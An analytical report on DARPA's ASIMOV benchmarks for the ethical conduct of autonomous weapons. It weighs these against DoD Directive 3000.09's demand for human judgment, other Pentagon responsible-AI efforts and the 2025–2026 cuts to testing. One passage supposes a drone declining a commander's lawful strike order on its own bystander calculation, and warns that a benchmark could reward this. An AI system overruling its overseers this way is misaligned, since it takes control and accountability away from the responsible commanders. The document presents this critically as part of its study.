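None of this was law by mid-October 2026. The committee sent its bill to the full Senate on June 15 as *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which has a section titled "Requirements for human oversight of use of force by the Department of Defense". Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July because of the war in Iran, and the House passed its own version 216 to 212 on July 22, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' bills on October 15 and used the committee's version for the Senate, which suggests that the full Senate had still not passed one.

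### The directive in ASIMOV's solicitation

The main text of ASIMOV's solicitation mentions DoD Directive 3000.09 twice and never uses the phrase "human judgment". In one place, it incorrectly describes the directive as leaving "no room for error". In the other, it lists harder scenarios for the program's second phase, which may involve "making engagement decisions that conform to DoD Directive 3000.09".

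DoD Directive 3000.09 mostly binds the people who design, test, approve and use weapons, so a machine's decision in a single engagement can neither comply with nor violate most of it. The main exception is the clause requiring a weapon to stay within its commander's constraints or else end the engagement or ask the operator for input. A drone could respect those constraints on every simulated mission while the Department violated the directive because nobody had trained the crew. A drone could also strike the wrong vehicle even though everyone had followed the directive, which accepts some risk of unintended engagements.

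The responsible principle changes in a similar way. In the Department's version, personnel exercise appropriate levels of "judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI. In DARPA's example of how to break the principle down, the behavior to look for is that "operators and the autonomous systems exercised due care". This wording includes the systems alongside the operators and omits the word "judgment".

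If the machine's care counts toward the score for "responsible", a careful drone could make up for an inattentive crew and score well, even though the principle makes responsibility the crew's duty. A drone also can't remain responsible in the sense the principle requires, because nobody can discipline or court-martial it. An engineer might understandably score the machine's care, since a simulator can record whether a drone checked a no-strike list.

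The scores could also hide a conflict between good behavior and human judgment. DARPA wants weapons to follow the commander's intent, and it also wants to test them on "commands that present ethical dilemmas". Suppose a commander lawfully orders an attack and the drone declines because it calculates that too many bystanders are nearby. A benchmark might reward the drone for restraint, even though it has overruled the commander, whose judgment the directive protects. The drone could instead report the bystanders and ask the commander whether to proceed, which the directive's clause on limits already allows for. A benchmark designed to account for human judgment would give credit for asking.

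### Where the scores would be good evidence

ASIMOV can help most with the directive's requirement that weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Live tests are expensive, and testers cannot put real civilians in the line of fire. A simulator can run the same mission thousands of times with more bystanders, worse communications or a more deceptive enemy. Simulation is also well suited to retesting. When software changes after the initial operational tests, the Department of Defense requires testers to use automated tools such as modeling and simulation "whenever feasible", and they can rerun an existing benchmark after each update.

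The directive has a place for thresholds like ASIMOV's. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. An ARL could become one of these thresholds if testers could show that it tracks real performance.

That condition is hard to meet. DARPA concedes that synthetic data can't fully reproduce what real sensors pick up, but says ASIMOV is meant to measure how a weapon reasons about an ethical problem, separately from how well it detects and recognizes objects. Testing the two separately helps show why a weapon failed, but to satisfy the directive, the weapon has to do both. A drone that never strikes a building it has identified as a clinic could still hit a clinic it has misidentified as a warehouse, so the officials who approve it would need ordinary sensor tests as well as ASIMOV's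 results.

Testers would also have to decide what counts as a failure. The 2023 definition of an unintended engagement explicitly includes unacceptable collateral damage, so Human Rights Watch seems wrong to read it as covering force against the wrong targets but no longer all unintended harm. A Pentagon official told the group that the 2023 change was meant to broaden the definition. If a drone hits the right tank and the blast wrecks the clinic next door, whether that counts as a failure depends on how much damage the law, the rules of engagement and the commander allowed, and someone has to put that limit into the simulator before the run.

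Limits of time and place are the easiest demand to test, because the simulator tracks the drone's exact position and can record whether the drone left its ten-kilometer square or kept hunting after its hour was up. The rest of a commander's intent is harder to test, because the scores can only cover intentions that somebody has written down. A commander who wants tanks stopped before they reach a bridge probably wants the bridge left standing, but may never mention it.

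The ability to disengage is on DARPA's list of candidate observables. A simulation can show that the algorithm stops when it receives an order to disengage, even halfway through an attack or when the order conflicts with its current plan. But it can't show that the order would arrive or that the physical switch would work. The REBAR paper acknowledges this limit in its own benchmark.

### Where they would be partial or missing

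The scores would help less with the requirement that the relevant people can audit and explain a weapon's technology. Test ports would show what the drone detected and which options it considered before it fired. DARPA also lists a "chain of evidence" among its candidate observables. A weapon built with such ports could keep the records of target selection that the Senate committee wants. But an officer investigating a bad strike may not understand a log that makes sense to the engineer who designed it, so testers would have to try the log with such officers to find out.

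This problem is worse for the parts of the directive most directly about human judgment. Operators must understand the weapon's capabilities and limits, and the interface must be readily understandable to them. The armed services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate levels of judgment. DARPA's partial list of candidate observables has 27 entries, covering such things as weather, the proximity of people and the accuracy of target identification. None of them measures what an operator sees, understands or has time to do.

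The scores don't show, for example, whether an operator would have time to stop a weapon. The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose design lets operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Suppose a drone takes eight seconds from choosing a target to hitting it, and an operator needs ten seconds to notice the choice, see that it is wrong and press the stop button. The simulated drone obeys every stop command it receives and passes the test. In the field, the command would always come two seconds late. ASIMOV's simulator could measure the drone's eight seconds, but measuring the operator's ten seconds requires experiments with people.

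The teams could run those experiments by connecting the simulator to a realistic control station, having trained crews use it, and recording how often the crews caught the drone's mistakes in time. This would fit the program, since DARPA's sample behavior for the responsible principle mentions operators. But it would be slow, because crews get tired, learn the scenarios and have other jobs, while software can run tens of thousands of missions without a break. A practical compromise would be to use the software to find the scenarios in which the drone is most likely to make mistakes, and then test crews on those.

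### Who sets the weights

Even where ASIMOV can measure the right things, people still have to judge how much each one counts. DARPA asked the teams to explain how they would weight the parts of their scores. Akay and colleagues at the University of New South Wales have people choose the ethical measures before the simulation and pick from the results afterward, but nobody steps in while the scenarios run. Their paper credits Defense Department funding but doesn't name ASIMOV.

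In their example, one weighting method gives two scenarios scores of 9.94 and 8.92. Another gives the same scenarios 4.77 and 9.86, which reverses the preference. The person who chose the method therefore determined which scenario was preferred, perhaps without knowing it.

Some results will hold under any sensible weighting, and testers can check which ones do, so the scores aren't arbitrary. But part of the human judgment in a strike would move from the commander to the people who designed the benchmark, who would choose the weights months or years earlier, without knowing the battlefield. If commanders are to remain responsible for the result, somebody has to tell them what the weights are and which conclusions depend on them.

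ASIMOV's separate levels for the five principles help a little here, because combining them into a single number would hide the trade-offs. If one weapon is at level 8 for reliable and 5 for governable, and another has those levels reversed, a commander choosing between them can at least see that the first is more reliable and the second more governable.

### What a commander could do with a score

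The best case for ASIMOV follows from the US view of human judgment. If a commander exercises judgment mainly by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, the commander needs to know how the weapon will behave in those conditions. REBAR's trial with a search drone showed, for example, that the drone should not operate where bystanders are likely. A commander who had that result could send the drone into open country and use something else near a town, instead of having to guess or trust the manufacturer.

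The score in this case informs the commander's judgment but does not measure it. It can do this only if the benchmark presents its results in a usable form. A battalion commander can act on "Fails to hold back near bystanders, even in easy conditions" but would learn very little from "ARL 40 with 83% confidence."

The main objection is that the important ethical decisions in war are hard to measure this way. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. DARPA's list includes an estimate of collateral damage and whether the force used was proportional, but it has no separate entry for military advantage. There is also no common unit for weighing military advantage against civilian lives. DARPA partly concedes the point in its solicitation, which limits the program to doctrine, law, rules of engagement and "ethical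 standards that can be enumerated". The score therefore omits any ethical consideration that cannot be enumerated, and a reader who sees only the score may not notice the omission.

Officials could also treat a passing ARL as proof of appropriate human judgment, even though the test involved no humans. Human Rights Watch makes a related criticism of the directive, which it says is worded as though weapons will be sufficiently robust once the required tests have taken place. There would be pressure to read scores generously, because DARPA expects quantitative standards to be critical to "wider acceptance of autonomy" and compares them to the standards that came before the spread of Bluetooth and Wi-Fi.

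The rejected applicants who mocked ASIMOV's contract awards had a different complaint, about who would write the benchmarks. Human Rights Watch wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that inherently operate without meaningful human control, and a better score would not change its position on either kind.

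## ASIMOV among the Pentagon's other responsible-AI efforts

The Pentagon's other responsible-AI tools, mostly checklists and guidance for the people who build and test AI, cover questions that an ASIMOV score doesn't, such as whether a drone's crew understands the system and whether its developers audited the training data. Two earlier DARPA programs also overlap with ASIMOV. DARPA's *ASIMOV*, the program's web page, describes the benchmarks as a "common language" for developmental and operational testers but doesn't mention any of these other efforts, so most of the connections are similarities of purpose.

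### Checklists for project teams

The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, published its Responsible AI Guidelines in November 2021. They turn the five ethical principles into questions for the company building an AI system and the officials managing the contract to answer during planning, development and deployment. During planning, for example, the team defines the task, chooses a baseline to compare the AI with, and works out how to roll the system back if it fails. The team records its answers in worksheets, and a bad enough answer can be a reason to change or drop the project.

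The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office built on those worksheets in its Responsible AI Toolkit, a website it released in November 2023 to help carry out the 2022 Pathway. A project team describes its system and works through an assessment called SHIELD, which runs from identifying the relevant risks to monitoring the system in use. The Toolkit suggests software and documents for dealing with each problem. The team ends up with a record of the risks it found and what it did about them.

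The developers of the tank-hunting drone might use the Toolkit to record that their target recognizer sometimes confuses tanks with tractors in snow. ASIMOV could then supply scenarios with snow, tractors and farmers, and the developers could add the results to their record. The two would complement each other, because a team can answer every Toolkit question honestly and still build a drone that attacks too readily, and a simulation might reveal the problem. The closest documented link between ASIMOV and the Toolkit is the Pathway, which DARPA's solicitation cites and the Toolkit puts into practice.

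### Guidance for testers

The Department's operational test office issued a manual in December 2024 on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in realistic use. In February 2025, the office of the under secretary for research and engineering issued a guidebook on developmental testing of AI. The guidance helps test teams turn a system's requirements, design and intended use into a test plan. It covers, among other things, whether the test data resemble real conditions, how well operators work with the system, and when a changed model needs new tests.

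ASIMOV would fit most easily here. The guidance lists what testers should examine but doesn't include a scale for ethical behavior, which ASIMOV is trying to develop for the same testers. The Department could eventually name an ASIMOV Reference in its guidance as an acceptable method. Testers would still need the rest of the guidance, especially for trials with real operators.

### In the Moment and URSA

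In the Moment, which DARPA announced in 2022, deals with decisions on which trusted experts disagree and no answer is clearly right. Its test case is medical triage, where a medic with several casualties and too few supplies has to decide whom to treat first. Researchers give human experts such scenarios and use the experts' choices to estimate attributes that drive their decisions. They then give an algorithm similar scenarios and score how closely its choices match those of a particular person or group. They also study whether people would be willing to delegate to a decision-maker who chose that way.

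ASIMOV measures a weapon against law, doctrine and other written standards, while In the Moment compares an algorithm's decisions with those of trusted experts. The second method could help address an omission in ASIMOV's solicitation, which doesn't explain how to determine the correct score for a scenario. If experts disagree about how difficult a scenario is, a team could report the range of their judgments instead of averaging them. However, matching a trusted expert doesn't make a decision right, and an algorithm aligned with a reckless officer would be reckless too. At least one contractor, Kitware, has worked on both programs.

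Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) began around 2019 and was meant to help ground troops tell threats from civilians in a city. In a scenario from DARPA's early description of the program, a sensor spots someone leaving the usual footpath and heading for a military base. A drone plays a warning over a loudspeaker. The person enters a building, leaves by another door and heads for the base again, so other drones give stronger warnings and record how the person responds. The system then alerts a human supervisor and summarizes what happened.

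Legal and ethical advisers worked with URSA's engineers from early on, when their objections could still change the design. ASIMOV's advisory group has a similar role, but it advises teams that are building a test rather than a product. The URSA scenario would make a good ASIMOV test, because a deaf pedestrian, a frightened one and an attacker could all react the same way to the loudspeaker.

| Effort | What goes in | What comes out | Main users | Connection to ASIMOV |
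|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Guidelines | Answers about a project's purpose, data and risks | Completed worksheets | Companies and contract managers | Same five principles |
| Responsible AI Toolkit | A project description and assessment answers | A record of risks and responses | Project teams | Both draw on the Pathway |
| Testing guidance | A system's requirements, design and intended use | A test plan | Developmental and operational testers | Same intended users |
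| In the Moment | Decisions by experts and algorithms | A score for how closely they match | Researchers | Similar purpose and a shared contractor |
| URSA | Data from sensors, drones and ground robots | An alert with evidence about a possible threat | Researchers, on behalf of ground troops | Similar use of ethical advisers |

### Policy since January 2025

The policies behind ASIMOV appear to have survived the change of administration in January 2025, at least formally. In its mid-2026 account of the Senate's draft bill, the Arms Control Association treated the 2023 directive as current policy and said the bill would write the directive's review process into law. The evidence that the 2020 principles and the 2022 Pathway survived is less direct. A congressional watchdog was still comparing AI projects with the Department's responsible-AI guidelines in October 2026, which it would have had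 little reason to do if the Department had abandoned them.

The directive may soon change, because the president ordered an update in June 2026. A month earlier, Senator Joni Ernst, the Republican chair of a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, had said that the Department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate" (The Cipher Brief). In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions, because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

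Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy memo changed the Department's priorities without formally repealing the five principles. It tells the Department to adopt AI much faster and argues that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Its passage on "responsible AI" rejects both models tuned to serve social ideology and suppliers' usage policies that would limit lawful military uses. The memo also calls for contracts to allow "any lawful use".

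A benchmark like ASIMOV is still possible, and a Department in a hurry might welcome faster tests. But the memo gives program managers less reason to pay for ethical performance beyond what the law requires, which the letters in Lockheed Martin's scoring system are meant to record. The equitable principle may also be harder to defend in an institution suspicious of anything resembling diversity policy. Giving up that principle for weapons would be a mistake, because unintended bias can get civilians killed.

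The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office lost some of its independence in August 2025, when the Department made it report to the under secretary for research and engineering. That official also oversees DARPA and developmental testing and takes part in the first stage of senior review. The change could make it easier to move ASIMOV's results into policy. It also gives one official much of the work of both promoting and checking military AI, which makes an independent test office more important.

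### The cut to operational testing

That independent office is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by more than half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Defense News' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*. He said an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work that the law didn't require, and that this work was slowing the delivery of weapons. Former senior defense officials agreed that the cut might speed things up but warned that it could remove independent oversight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

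A year later, both sides could find some support in a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO (2026) found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. They also lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

The office had also reduced the number of programs it oversees. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO asked whether the office needs explicit requirements to oversee classified programs and those on a faster acquisition path called the middle tier. An autonomous drone could easily be in either group. GAO also asked whether the Department needs its own repository for digital test data, which a contractor currently manages. Such a repository would help ASIMOV too, since testers must compare a score with later results to find out whether it predicts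 anything.

For fiscal 2027, the Department asked for a further cut. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which uses the name the Department adopted in September 2025, gives these figures in millions of dollars:

| Budget line | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test office, total | 336.1 | 112.4 |
| Of which: operational test and evaluation | 151.5 | 101.4 |
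| Of which: live-fire testing | 108.1 | 11.0 |
| Of which: test activities and analyses | 76.5 | 0 |
| Test and evaluation science and technology | 1,674.1 | 3,834.1 |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | 225.9 | 54,599.7 |

The operational test office's total budget falls by two-thirds. The line closest to ASIMOV's purpose loses a third, while live-fire testing, which examines the damage weapons do and how well equipment survives it, loses about nine-tenths. The budget table doesn't include reasons for the cuts, and Hegseth's 2025 explanation was about staff. Some of the work may have moved to other budget lines.

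The Department is cutting some spending on testing, but it is more than doubling its request for test and evaluation science and technology, which pays for developing new test methods and equipment. A benchmark like ASIMOV's could benefit from that kind of money. But better test technology doesn't replace the people who decide whether a test was realistic and tell the secretary and Congress when a weapon fails. The Senate committee's draft would give the shrinking office more to do by requiring it to ensure that autonomous weapons work as anticipated against adaptive enemies.

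The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. These records could be more useful to ASIMOV than further simulations. If drones that scored high on the benchmark kept appearing in the repository, testers would know the benchmark was flawed.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group develops, tests and fields large numbers of drones and other uncrewed systems. Its requested budget for 2027 is about 240 times its 2026 budget and nearly 11 times the request for all of DARPA. About 98% of the group's request is "mandatory" funding, which Congress would have to provide outside the annual appropriations bills, so the increase is far from certain. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists $102.5 billion of the $350 billion mandatory request under "Next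 Generation Technology and Autonomy".

These figures cover development, production and much else, so they don't show how much the Department will spend on testing each drone. A large drone program will probably pay for many tests of its own. But the group would then be testing weapons it is also under pressure to field quickly, and a much smaller independent office would be checking its work.

The Department has also been reorganizing how it manages these weapons. In a memo reported in July 2026, Hegseth created a single portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On September 30, he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each armed service would set up a component of it (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth,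 service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The aim is to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters and adopt cheap drones in large numbers. Hegseth compared them to the English longbows that defeated French armor at Agincourt in 1415. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo calls for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. The planners were to consult Congress by the end of December about giving the command powers over acquisition and other matters that normally belong to the services, and to name a commander by January 7. A new combatant command must be authorized by law, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

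The memo's mission statement is about building affordable uncrewed weapons rapidly and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. It doesn't mention testing or human judgment, but the omission isn't very significant, since mission statements are short and Directive 3000.09 would apply to the command anyway. A more practical problem is that the directive makes the services responsible for much of the testing and training. If the new command takes over some of their powers, the Department will have to decide which of those duties to transfer as well.

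The command could be a natural customer for ASIMOV. A single headquarters that buys many kinds of drones has more use for a common scale than separate offices that each buy one kind. The command would also have a strong incentive to prefer a benchmark that most drones pass.

### ASIMOV's current status

DARPA announced ASIMOV's contracts in December 2024. If work began then and the two 12-month phases ran back to back, the second would end around December 2026. Arizona State University described its contract with the University of New South Wales as "multiyear", but DARPA had kept the option not to fund the second phase.

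Budget documents suggest but don't confirm that the work continued. HigherGov's *Network-Centric Warfare Technology*, a commercial summary of one DARPA budget line, lists programs developing benchmarks for the "ethical readiness of autonomous military systems". DARPA moved that work to another budget line for fiscal 2026, where HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development* lists an effort to establish ethical benchmarks for such systems. Neither summary names ASIMOV, but the description fits it closely.

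DARPA therefore seems to have wanted money for ASIMOV in 2026, when the second phase was due. That makes a second phase likely but doesn't prove it happened, because the money could have been for finishing the first. It's also unclear how much DARPA wanted. *DARPA’s Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (Forecast International, 2026) puts the 2026 request for the project containing the benchmarks at $445.3 million, but that project also covers submarine propulsion, defenses against drone raids and other work. The Department of War's 2027 budget table shows only the broader budget line, for which DARPA requested $1.57 billion, slightly less than the $1.62 billion it had for 2026. ASIMOV's share could have grown, shrunk or disappeared without changing that total much.

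DARPA has at best partly fulfilled its promise to make the tools available to everyone. The papers on REBAR and SEED-SET explain how those methods work, so other researchers can criticize them and try to build their own versions. But DARPA doesn't offer a benchmark or simulator to download on its program page, where it says ASIMOV will build the foundation for future benchmarks "if successful".

The page doesn't name any weapons program that has used the scores either. A senior review could have used them without anyone outside the Department knowing, since officials don't discuss individual reviews. That seems unlikely, though, because the most detailed published results come from a basic search drone in a simulator.
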